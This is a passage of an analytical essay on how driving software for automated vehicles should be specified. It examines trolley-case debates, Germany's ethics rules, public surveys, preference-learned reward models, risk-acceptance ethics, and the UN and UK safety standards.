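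A strict ranking of what the car should avoid hitting does not work well either. Goodall discusses a design by Gerdes and Thornton in which the car's first priority is to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects. Such a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle, even though braking would guarantee a much gentler crash.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that trolley cases would be useful even if no car ever faced one. A simplified case lets us isolate one feature of an action and test whether it matters morally, just as the ideal gas law helps predict how real gases behave even though none of them is ideal. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake and let him hit them, or accelerate into him, killing him and saving the crowd. If only the amount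 of harm mattered, the car would have to ram him. Keeling thinks this demands too much, so the difference between doing harm and allowing it must matter too.

That is a good argument against a specification that only counts casualties, but it does not support a clause that chooses a victim from the details of a crash. Keeling accepts a decisive objection to such algorithms. They need data on how many people are involved and how likely each is to survive, which the car is assumed to have, and they require explicit rules where engineers now mostly use learned networks. He wants designers to use trolley cases to work out what makes an action right, long before any crash.

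### Why critics would leave it out

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, objects that the assumptions behind trolley cases are in tension. As Keeling explains the objection, a car travelling slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face a dilemma, while a car travelling fast enough to face one probably lacks the control to choose.

We can check this with the reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s² used earlier. If the car can also accelerate sideways at 6 m/s², moving 2 m to get round a person takes about 0.8 s after the reaction time. At 30 km/h the car needs 11 m to steer round the person but only 10 m to stop, so whenever it has room to swerve, it also has room to stop. At 50 km/h it needs about 18 m to swerve and 23 m to stop. If the person appears 20 m ahead, the car can swerve but can't stop, and it might swerve into somebody else. The two distances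 are equal at about 35 km/h, or at 25 km/h if moving 1 m is enough. Himmelreich's objection is therefore strong on a slow street with parked vans and weaker on a faster road.

The outcomes of real crashes are also uncertain. Keeling reports that Nyholm and Smids (2016) consider reasoning about risks "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes. They also point out that trolley cases leave out who caused the danger and what the manufacturer owes its passengers. Keeling replies that a car can't maximise expected utility until somebody has decided what has utility, and that trolley cases help with that decision. He seems right that uncertainty doesn't make the value of outcomes irrelevant. But people may reasonably treat a one-in-a-million risk and a certain death differently, so a principle that works for certain deaths may not carry over to small risks. Goodall raises a similar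 problem with the sums governments use to value safety improvements. The US transport department's figure of $9.4 million per prevented death does not entitle anyone to kill a person by paying that amount.

Critics add that the dilemmas are rare and that it is better to prevent them. The car that meets the child 8 m ahead at 30 km/h could have stopped in time at 20 km/h. A manufacturer would probably save more people by spending a year on approach speed than by spending it on deciding whom to hit. This argument is about priorities, however, and the clause on unavoidable crashes is still needed because the car will do something in such a crash even if its specification doesn't mention them.

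A short rule could be enough to cover unavoidable crashes. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) argues that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. He bases this on how moral and legal responsibility are distributed in traffic, and he reaches the same conclusion even if diverting the tram is assumed to be right. Under his rule, the car on the street with the van brakes and stays in its lane. Other people can predict what it will do, and it doesn't need to count the people at risk. Taken literally, the rule would forbid almost every swerve, because leaving the lane always imposes some risk, so someone would have to set a level of risk low enough to ignore. The rule also forbids slightly endangering one person to save five from almost certain death, which many people would find too strict.

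### Testing the German rules

Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of philosophers, lawyers, engineers, theologians and industry representatives to settle such questions. The commission's 2017 report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, set out twenty rules. In August 2017, the government adopted a plan to implement them, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

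Rule 5 requires designers to prevent dilemmas from arising. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Rule 8 states that a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the situation, so nobody can standardise or program it in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and any offsetting of victims against one another. It adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't. The table applies these rules to four choices.

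| The car must either … | Result under the rules |
|---|---|
| hit a dog or hit a cyclist | It hits the dog. |
| hit a child or hit an adult | Age may not count, and no other rule decides. |
| stay in lane and hit two people, or swerve and hit one | The rules leave this open. |
| hit a child or steer its passenger into a wall | It depends on what "sacrifice" means. |

Even the simple rule of putting people before property has exceptions. The commission acknowledges that damaging property could cause an oil spill or cut off a city's electricity, and so hurt more people than it saves. It kept the rule because engineers can implement it now and it should work in most cases.

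The commission's members could not fully agree on the third choice and recommended more research. The commission rejects sacrificing one person to save several, and classifies any killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong. But it also compares programming a car to minimise casualties with compulsory vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but vaccination is in everyone's interest beforehand, when nobody knows who will be harmed. By the same reasoning, the programming could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". When several people are already in danger, the commission thinks it reasonable to choose the action that kills the fewest people.

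The condition of equal benefit is hard to meet. A car that always spares the larger group gives more protection to people who travel in groups than to people who travel alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this policy cuts a bus passenger's yearly risk of death from 10 in a million to 4, and a lone cyclist's from 10 to 8. Both have a reason to accept it, but the cyclist benefits much less. The rules prohibit the policy if "in equal measure" means an equal reduction in risk, but allow it if everybody only has to gain something.

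For the fourth choice, the commission refuses to oblige anyone in a car to die for others. It also says that those involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice the uninvolved, and a child on the pavement seems clearly uninvolved. If braking in lane and hitting her counts as sacrificing her, the car must hit the wall, which imposes on the passenger the duty that the commission rejects. Otherwise, the car may brake and hit her. The second reading is more natural, but the commission doesn't state it in its rules.

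An article by the Technical University of Munich, *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, sums up the commission's view under the heading "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". Programmers can't entirely avoid deciding, because programming a car to brake in its lane also affects who dies. Still, the rules exclude some designs. For example, a manufacturer may not program a car to prefer hitting old people, and an examiner can check that. Cases the rules don't settle need a further principle, and many researchers have looked for one in public opinion.

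### Asking the public

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys, each of 182 to 451 Americans, for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives saved.

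The participants did not want such a car for themselves. In the third survey, they imagined riding with another person, in some cases a family member, and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car out of 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among different algorithms. They typically gave the self-sacrificing one 50 points when asked how moral it was, 50 when asked how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and 33 when asked what they would buy.

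A regulator could require every car to minimise casualties, but most participants opposed that too. The median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the requirement could therefore cause more deaths by delaying safer cars. Suppose automated cars would save 1,000 lives a year and the requirement would save one more each year. If it delayed the cars by one year, it would take a thousand years to make up the loss.

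What people say about an imaginary purchase is weak evidence of what they would do, as Bonnefon and colleagues partly acknowledge when they say these attitudes may not last. People who hail a driverless taxi also don't buy its software, and few are likely to ask how it would behave in a dilemma. The surveys do show that "what people want" can have two answers. A car would sacrifice its passenger if its specification followed people's moral judgments, but protect the passenger if it followed their purchase preferences. The moral judgments seem the better guide because the purchase preferences partly measure self-interest, but that reason doesn't come from the survey results.

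The Moral Machine, a website created at MIT, put similar choices to far more people, and Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018. Visitors saw two possible outcomes of a crash, which differed in who would die, and chose one. Pacific Standard's *Is the Trolley Problem Derailing the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars?* describes comparisons between jaywalkers and people crossing legally, old people and young ones, and people of different social standing. The dataset contains more than 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026).

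A sample that large nearly eliminates random error. In the first survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, with 182 people, the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 69% to 82%. But a larger sample doesn't correct for who chose to visit the website, or make the questions more like real driving. The visitors knew who would die, whereas a car has only probabilities. They also knew each person's age or status, which the German rules forbid the car to use. And since preferences varied widely between cultures, an average of all the answers might describe a policy that no country wants.

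*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* objects to any use of dilemmas to validate algorithms, because philosophers did not design them for that purpose. Philosophers use dilemmas to find out why we judge two similar cases differently, so the most common answer should not be treated as the correct one when testing a car. Zenzic's *The Trolley Problem* warns that obsessing about such cases could delay technology that would prevent many ordinary crashes. The philosopher Pamela Robinson, however, told Pacific Standard that trolley cases help persuade people who doubt that ethics matters for automated cars. Even if the cases do this well, they may still be a poor source of instructions for the cars.

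### Turning choices into a score

Surveys can cover only a limited number of situations, but a car has to act in every situation it meets. Preference learning is meant to fill this gap by training software to predict which of two actions people would choose. Engineers usually do this in four steps.

1. They show people pairs of trajectories and ask which is better in each pair.
2. They build a reward model, usually a neural network, which gives every trajectory τ a score R(τ) by adding up scores for the individual actions in it.
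3. They adjust the network until its scores predict people's choices as well as possible.
4. They train the driving policy by trial and error to choose actions with high scores.

The third step needs a formula that converts scores into predicted choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. For each pair that people have judged, training adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to their choice. A confident wrong prediction therefore receives a much larger penalty than an uncertain one.

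Suppose that 80% of people prefer waiting behind the cyclist to overtaking her with 80 cm to spare, and 80% prefer overtaking with 80 cm to overtaking with 30 cm. Each preference corresponds to a difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points. The model adds the two differences and predicts that 94% would rather wait than overtake with 30 cm, although no one was asked to compare those two options. Such predictions allow a few thousand comparisons to cover a huge number of situations, but they could be wrong, because people's judgments may not add up in this way.

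The scores have two limitations that matter for a specification. First, only differences count. Adding 100 points to every trajectory leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a score can rank two ways of passing the van but can't show that either is safe enough. Second, the size of a difference reflects how strongly people agree, not how much is at stake. If 99% would rather lose two seconds than scratch a parked car, the model scores the delay about 4.6 points above the scratch. If 80% would rather wait than pass the cyclist closely, it scores waiting only 1.4 points above the close pass. A car that adds up these points would pass the cyclist closely to avoid scratching the parked car, which few people would want.

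### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head* (August 2026), Mbrice, Ali and colleagues applied this method to unavoidable crashes. They wrote 200 scenarios in which braking could not prevent a collision, and described each with 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction. The software could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They trained it on 160 of the scenarios and kept the other 40 for testing.

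Two people with no formal training in ethics, from "a general collegiate population", compared pairs of trajectories and chose the one they considered more ethical. A reward model trained on their choices supplied 70% of the software's training signal, and fixed safety rules supplied the rest. Mbrice and colleagues then checked how often the software chose the action labelled as hitting the fewest pedestrians. It did so in 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5%).

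The software reached a peak accuracy of 90.3% during training when it learned only from a hand-designed reward, without human feedback. That peak was not measured on the same 40 scenarios, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large. The software could therefore learn to minimise casualties when the reward favoured doing so, which rules out some technical explanations for the poor result.

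Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and disliked actively redirecting harm, and that the software faithfully learned this. The evidence is thin. The trained software never swerved left in the 200 scenarios, although the label required it in half of them. Software that always swerved left would have matched the label more often. A dislike of redirecting harm could explain why the trained software often stayed on course, but not why it swerved right and never left, since no plausible moral view objects to one direction. A fault in the reward model seems at least as likely, and Mbrice and colleagues report that the model overfitted to noise in the preferences.

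Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two raters' judgments don't support claims about people in general. Other studies found different results. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) reports that people in a virtual car mostly chose to minimise harm. Most participants in the first survey by Bonnefon and colleagues also approved of saving the greater number.

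The choice of label also needs a defence, because an accuracy of 42.5% measures disagreement with one moral theory. If the aim was to learn what the raters thought, the software should have been tested on whether it predicts their choices in new scenarios. There was no reason to ask raters if the aim was to minimise casualties. Mbrice and colleagues make a similar point when they ask whether human feedback is a suitable way to build in a particular theory. They also tested a second label, "Kantian", which always requires the car to stay on course. The software learned it reliably, but they treat this only as a check that the training setup works, because a program that ignored its input would do equally well.

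### Learning from ordinary driving

People know far more about overtaking cyclists than about choosing whom to hit in an unavoidable crash, so their judgments of ordinary driving may be more useful. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou and colleagues (2021) asked people to compare different ways of driving through the same traffic scene, and tested how well scores on a set of driving rules accounted for their preferences. This can show where a rulebook's order of priority differs from what people find reasonable.

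Such ratings work best for things people can see, such as how much room a cyclist gets or how sharply a car brakes. They are a poor guide to rare dangers. In the earlier example, a pedestrian stepped out 8 m ahead of the car once in every 100,000 passes of the van. Someone could watch clips of a car passing at 50 km/h for weeks without seeing anybody step out, and might rate it above a car that crawled past for no visible reason. If a child stepped out in every clip, the same person would probably want the car to crawl past every van in the city. The ratings would therefore depend mostly on which clips the engineers selected.

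Engineers can also skip the ratings and learn from what drivers do. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, developed a method for finding the unwritten rules that people follow. It starts with a known reward, for example for reaching a destination quickly, and assumes that a demonstrator chooses a trajectory with a probability proportional to

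e^(reward − penalty).

The penalty is unknown, so the software estimates it by comparing how often the demonstrators did something, such as crossing a line, with how often its current model predicts they would. If they did it less often than predicted, the software raises the penalty and repeats the comparison until the model's predictions match the demonstrations.

Suppose that crossing the solid line to overtake would save time worth 1.8 points, but drivers cross only one time in ten and otherwise wait. The odds of crossing are one to nine, so e^(1.8 − penalty) = 1/9, and the penalty is about 4. A car that learned this would normally wait too, but it would cross the line if the time saved were worth more than 4 points. The method therefore produces weights like those discussed earlier, with the same risk that a long enough delay outweighs any rule.

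Glazier and colleagues tested the method on small grids, where a simulated agent moved towards a goal and lost 50 points for breaking a hidden constraint. The method recovered constraints about as well as the best earlier method and could also handle actions with uncertain results. The result is useful for assessing the algorithm, but the grids contained no traffic, and real drivers don't follow a tidy list of hidden rules.

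Drivers also behave badly in consistent ways. If most of them pass cyclists too closely, the software will infer only a small penalty for it. *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2019) finds that people depart systematically from the choices that would maximise their expected utility, particularly when they interact with other drivers. A model of these biases helps a car predict what an oncoming driver will do, but the car should not copy the biases. In Goodall's more extreme example, a driver pushes a nearby vehicle into oncoming traffic to save himself. Goodall would rather have people score recorded crashes and near misses without time pressure, so that the software learns what they approve of instead of what they do in a panic.

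He would also keep fixed rules around whatever the software learns. Engineers can do this by training the policy under separate limits, as Li and Okhrin did with risk. The reward can come from people's preferences, while the limits cover harms that no preference may override. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) point out in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with the wrong objective can't be safe, however good its algorithm is. Fixed limits reduce the damage from a wrongly learned preference, if the limits themselves are right.

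### Whose judgments, on which cases

Suppose nine out of ten raters only drive and the tenth also cycles. Of those who only drive, 60% prefer a car that overtakes closely to one that waits, but only 5% of the cyclists do. Overall, 54.5% prefer the close pass, so the reward model learns to favour it. If half the raters were cyclists, the figure would be 32.5%, and the model would learn to favour waiting. Engineers could not discover the right mix of raters by collecting more ratings, because it depends on how much say the people at risk should have.

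Himmelreich treats questions like this as political because people disagree about moral principles. He argues that a car's values should come from a compromise that society can broadly accept. Keeling agrees that broad acceptance is necessary but denies that it is enough. If a majority wanted cars to follow an immoral principle, there would still be a moral reason to refuse. The cyclists' case supports Keeling, since a majority made up of drivers could vote for quicker journeys that leave cyclists worse off. Voting can legitimately settle many details, but it needs some limits to protect people who are outvoted.

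The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of raters. Goodall warns that software trained on too narrow a set of scenarios can learn morals nobody intended. If every training example with a cyclist also has an empty opposite lane, the software may learn to give cyclists plenty of room without learning what to do when a car is coming. To prevent this, someone has to list the situations the examples must cover, which is much of the work that learning was supposed to save.

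A learned reward is also harder to inspect than a written rule. Goodall points out that a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own passengers inside a neural network, and that people might discover it only from years of crash statistics. He hopes researchers will find ways to extract readable rules from such networks, but warns that some decisions may not fit any rule and some rules may be too complicated to follow.

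Examiners can test for some forbidden preferences without understanding the network. They could simulate the same unavoidable crash twice, changing only the apparent age of the person in the car's path, and compare the trajectories, which should match under the German rules. While a crash is still avoidable, however, the car should treat a child differently from an adult, because a child is more likely to run into the road. Software that learned both behaviors from the same ratings may not separate them, so someone has to define when age must stop affecting the car's trajectory before the car can pass or fail the test.

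## Setting the level of risk to accept

A car that ignores the age of everyone in its path can still be too dangerous to allow on the road, so its specification also needs to state how much risk the car may impose. That level can't be zero, because anything that moves poses some risk. Whoever sets it owes an explanation to the people who will bear the risk, including those who never wanted automated cars.

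### A right against risk

Most of us think we have a right not to be injured by others. The right seems to cover risk as well, since a man who fires a rifle across a playground wrongs the children even if he misses. But every car that passes a pedestrian puts her at some risk. If her right not to be put at risk is absolute, it rules out all driving, as well as cycling past her.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson deals with this problem in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) and in his book *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). He keeps the right not to be exposed to risk but lets other considerations override it. Those who create the risk must therefore show why they may expose the pedestrian to it, and she doesn't have to show that it is too high.

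Even a very small risk needs justification, because small risks add up. If 1,000 cars pass a person every day, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing her, her chance of being killed this way is about one in 2,700 per year. The justification therefore has to cover the practice of driving as a whole, not just each pass.

Philosophers have looked to consent, mutual benefit and a fair exchange of risks to justify a level of risk. A test case for all three is a woman whose home is on the street with the van, who walks everywhere and never takes a robotaxi.

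Consent works fairly well for passengers, who can decline the ride. A pedestrian hasn't agreed to the risk, and if her agreement were required, so would everyone else's be, and one objector could stop all traffic. Going outdoors hardly counts as consent, because she has to buy food and can't realistically stay at home for ever. Some philosophers appeal instead to what she would agree to if she were reasonable, but to apply that test we must already know which risks it is reasonable to accept.

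A regulator who relied on benefit could add up everyone's gains and risks and allow robotaxis if the total came out positive. Hansson objects that such a sum lets gains to some people offset risks to others, much as Rawls objected to adding up gains and losses across different people. He wants the person at risk to gain something herself. The woman might gain even though she never rides in a robotaxi. Suppose 1,000 human-driven cars pass her each day, and robotaxis replace 300 of them but also add 200 new journeys because they are cheap. If a robotaxi endangers her half as much as a human driver does, her total risk falls by 5%. If it endangers her only 10% less, her risk rises by 15%. Her risk falls only if a robotaxi poses less than 60% of the risk a human driver does.

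The third answer is that driving is an exchange. I may expose you to the risks of my driving because you may expose me to the risks of yours, and we are both better off than if neither of us could drive. The woman doesn't drive, so she gets no such permission in return. Hansson therefore widens the exchange. He holds that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The woman relies on ambulances, buses and deliveries, and she imposes other kinds of risk on her neighbours, perhaps by cooking with gas.

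This seems to me the best of the answers, but it justifies less than it first appears to. The need for ambulances and deliveries justifies having traffic, but it doesn't justify a robotaxi passing her door at 50 km/h when it could do 30. If robotaxis raise her risk and give her nothing in return, their operator can't claim that the arrangement works to her advantage. A specification that applies Hansson's criterion must therefore limit the risk to people outside the car as well as the total risk.

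Compensation could be part of the exchange. In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, Marco Conner, policy counsel to the victims' organisation Families for Safe Streets, proposes an industry fund that would pay injured people up to a set amount without requiring them to prove fault. The woman would be better off with such a fund than with years of litigation, though it can't help her if the car kills her.

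### One car, several standards

Regulators and campaigners have proposed several levels of acceptable risk.

- The car must be free of unreasonable risk. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require manufacturers to show this for both occupants and other road users.
- The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver.
- The car must cause less harm per mile than the average driver.
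- Under a "positive risk balance", total harm must fall once the cars are in use. Germany's ethics commission made this a condition of licensing in 2017.
- Families for Safe Streets proposes a "Gain & Guard Rule". Cars must be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and never worse than them in any single operational design domain.

The next table shows serious injuries per 100 million miles, using invented numbers. Main roads by day account for 70% of the miles, main roads at night for 25%, and streets near schools for 5%.

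| | Main roads, day | Main roads, night | Near schools | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 20 | 40 | 20 | 25 |
| Competent and careful driver | 12 | 20 | 10 | 13.9 |
| Car A | 1 | 1 | 30 | 2.45 |
| Car B | 10 | 20 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Car C | 18 | 36 | 18 | 22.5 |

Car A is very safe except near schools, where it is less safe than the average driver. Car B is twice as safe as the average driver everywhere, and Car C is 10% safer everywhere. To apply the positive risk balance, suppose also that cheap automated travel leads people to travel 20% further.

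| Standard | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the average driver | pass | pass | pass |
| Positive risk balance | pass | pass | fail |
| Competent and careful driver, on average | pass | pass | fail |
| Competent and careful driver, in each setting | fail | pass | fail |
| Ten times safer on average | pass | fail | fail |
| Never worse than human drivers in any setting | fail | pass | pass |

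A car can beat the average driver without achieving a positive risk balance. Car C causes fewer injuries per mile than the average driver, but over 120 million miles it would cause 27 injuries, compared with 25 before. None of the three cars satisfies both halves of the Gain & Guard Rule.

Conner's second condition also depends on how driving is divided into settings. If the manufacturer of Car A merged the streets near schools with the main roads by day, the car's rate for the combined setting would be 2.9, compared with 20 for human drivers. The car would then pass without having changed. A regulator that adopts the rule should therefore define the settings itself.

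Conner defends the factor of ten by comparing "safer than humans" to judging a new seat belt by whether it works better than no belt. The comparison does less damage to that standard than he intends, because people should wear a mediocre belt if the only alternative is none. His argument is stronger if a higher standard is achievable, and he thinks it is, because Waymo claims to be roughly eight to twelve times safer than human drivers. He acknowledges that its data are limited and need more independent checking. He wants the required factor to rise to 100 in the long term, with commercial aviation as the model. However, airlines mostly endanger their own passengers, who chose to fly, while cars also endanger pedestrians, including children who may step out from behind parked vans.

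"Unreasonable risk" does not appear in the second table because no figure defines it. A regulator could justifiably call Car A's risk unreasonable, despite its low total, if the maker could fix the fault the car has near schools. The phrase has long been used in American law. In comments to NHTSA, the organisation Consumer Reports (2026) points out that it is part of the statutory definition of motor vehicle safety, and that NHTSA mostly decides what is unreasonable when it investigates defects and breaches of standards. The meaning is therefore settled case by case, usually once the vehicles are on the road, but someone writing a specification needs to know it earlier.

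A proposal from SAE, an engineering association, shows how hard it is to state an acceptable level of risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises the proposal as saying that a performance problem would count as an unreasonable risk only if, judging by its frequency and severity, it presents an unreasonable risk within the system's declared domain. This definition is circular, but engineers can measure frequency and severity.

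### What the UN adopted, and when it binds

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted the UN rules at its 22–26 June 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Because countries belong to different treaties, it adopted two texts on a shared technical basis, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation (GTR). The two types differ in legal force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN Regulations, made under a 1958 treaty, bind the countries that apply them, and those countries recognise one another's approvals. GTRs, made under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States and China, are non-binding templates for national rules.

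Draft UN Regulation 185, the binding text voted on in June, is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected its entry into force to take about a month, but the formal notice of 30 July 2026 gives the treaty's members six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. It will not take effect in a country that has objected or has given notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date.

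The other text, GTR 26, needs no such waiting period, but it doesn't change any country's law by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) states that once WP.29 has endorsed a GTR, each member should begin the process of incorporating all or part of it, and a member that finds it cannot do so tells WP.29 why in writing. The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026) records that in July NHTSA began collecting comments for an update of its voluntary guidance, a process that will run until at least July 2027. China told the UN working party that it was preparing a national regulation based on the GTR, with more detailed provisions.

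Neither text contains a number that determines whether a car is safe enough. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The regulation's comparison with a competent and careful human driver applies only "as a general concept".

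Who decides whether a car satisfies these words depends on where it is sold. Sidley notes that authorities in the EU test and approve a vehicle before anyone may sell it, whereas manufacturers in the US certify their own vehicles. Consumer Reports told NHTSA that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria, which manufacturers need to certify a car and NHTSA needs to check the claim.

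### Who is the competent and careful driver?

The UN's guidance document was meant to help with this. In May 2026 the UK proposed that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, and named two approaches. A later version, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes the driver as a "technology-neutral comparator" and lets manufacturers combine approaches, without presuming that any one is better. It also calls for care in selecting and interpreting data on human drivers. In November the UN working party submitted the whole guidance document to WP.29.

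The first approach uses a reference driver, usually a simple model of how a person reacts to an emergency. The second compares the car's behaviour with what good drivers do. The two can lead to opposite conclusions about the street with the van. In the earlier case, the child steps out 8 m ahead of an automated car doing 30 km/h, and the car hits her at about 17 km/h. A reference driver who starts from the same speed and needs a full second to react would hit her at 30 km/h, before braking at all, so the automated car is clearly better. But a careful driver might have slowed to 18 km/h because of the van and, even with the same slow reaction, would have stopped after about 7 m, before reaching the child.

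A model that begins when the child appears, like Waymo's comparison after the Santa Monica crash, leaves out how the car approached. This is a good reason to prefer the behavioural comparison here, but its weakness is that people disagree about how much a careful driver slows down for a van. With the reference driver, everyone who uses the same reaction time at least gets the same answer.

Manufacturers can also base the benchmark on crash statistics, but it then depends on whose crashes they exclude. Britain's Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, cites a figure that human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Great Britain in 2020. If a careful driver made none of those errors, and each of those collisions would then not have happened, the benchmark would be 12% of the present number of collisions. If careful drivers are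 only sober and attentive, and still sometimes misjudge gaps, it would be much higher. Both readings of "careful" are possible, and the second gives engineers a far easier target.

For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining the careful and competent driver more concretely, as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Engineers could record how such people drive, but they would still have to decide which habits matter, since an examiner might check mirrors very well and have a poor sense of when children leave school.

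### Britain's draft principles

The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) states that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for safe human driving in Great Britain. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles that aims for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer with these cars than without them. The second aim is a positive risk balance. Car C would fail both aims.

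The department published its draft on 17 June 2026. It proposes that self-driving vehicles should

1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code;
2. keep control of the vehicle at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt their driving to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety in Great Britain for all;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly the most vulnerable;
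8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design;
10. take account of the particular territory where they operate.

The draft has no legal force until the government adopts a final statement. Ministers would then need to have particular regard to the principles when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle.

The department left out three principles raised in an earlier call for evidence. It regards the ability to drive without human monitoring as implicit in the other principles, and thinks other parts of the regulatory system can better handle cyber resilience and explainability. It also left out seat belts, passengers' wellbeing, software updates, cooperation with investigators and the sharing of lessons from incidents. Conditions attached to a car's authorisation and licences for operators are meant to cover these. Most of this division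 is sensible, but explainability matters to the principles themselves. An examiner who sees a car slow down beside the van would want to know whether it slowed in case a child stepped out or because it misclassified the van as a queue of traffic.

The consultation calls it "unrealistic" to expect no collisions, because automated cars differ from people and may bring new risks, especially in mixed traffic. The department considered setting the standard above that of a careful and competent driver. Some respondents wanted this, and a study the department cites found that a higher level could greatly increase public support. But nobody had defined a higher standard, and the department feared that one would add to the international requirements and delay the cars. One respondent also warned that very cautious cars might provoke aggressive driving by others. The department therefore chose equivalence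 to a careful and competent driver as a minimum.

Earlier, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had put three possible standards to the public: a competent and careful driver, a human driver who does not cause an accident through his own fault, and overall safety better than the average driver's. The second standard, like the guarantee in RSS, is only about blame. Respondents agreed that automated cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but on little else.

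A respondent to the later call for evidence suggested a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department gives several reasons for preferring a standard based on behaviour. No fleet yet operates at scale in Great Britain, so there would be too little data for a statistically sound conclusion. Risk varies between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Collision figures also arrive too late, because a minister must decide before the cars are on the road. People in the department's public workshops also mostly described good driving in terms of behaviour.

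These are strong reasons against a numerical test before authorisation, but the case for relying on behaviour is weaker. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This inference works fairly well for people. An examiner watches a learner for half an hour and assumes that someone who stops for pedestrians in dry weather will also stop for them in the rain. Software, however, can drive well for years and then fail in a way that no human would, as when a classifier labels two nearly identical frames differently. The department itself says that the cars differ from people, which weakens the inference.

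The principles are also much less precise than a specification. The third calls for "contextually appropriate action", from which an engineer cannot work out whether to pass the van at 30 km/h or at 10. The consultation says that better road safety should not come at the expense of any group, but the sixth principle forbids only a "disproportionate" increase in a group's risk. If a fleet prevented a hundred injuries to drivers and caused five more to cyclists, it would violate the consultation's wording, but its operator could argue that five is proportionate and that the fleet therefore complies with the principle.

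### Is a lower total enough?

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Philip Koopman, the engineer whose safe-distance calculations appeared earlier, and the law professor William Widen accept that automated cars should reduce total harm but argue that this isn't a sufficient test. A lower total can hide a shift of risk onto vulnerable people, or negligent driving. A human driver who runs a red light and hits someone can't excuse himself with twenty years of careful driving, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to let a company offset one car's negligence with the good conduct of the others. Regulators already order recalls for dangerous defects without asking whether the model is safer than average.

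They would therefore hold a car to several requirements, covering its net risk, its treatment of vulnerable groups, and the absence of negligent driving and serious defects. Car A would fail because of its record near schools, despite having by far the lowest total.

The usual argument against strict standards is that they delay automated cars and so lead to more road deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across a wide range of simulated futures, allowing the cars earlier nearly always saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

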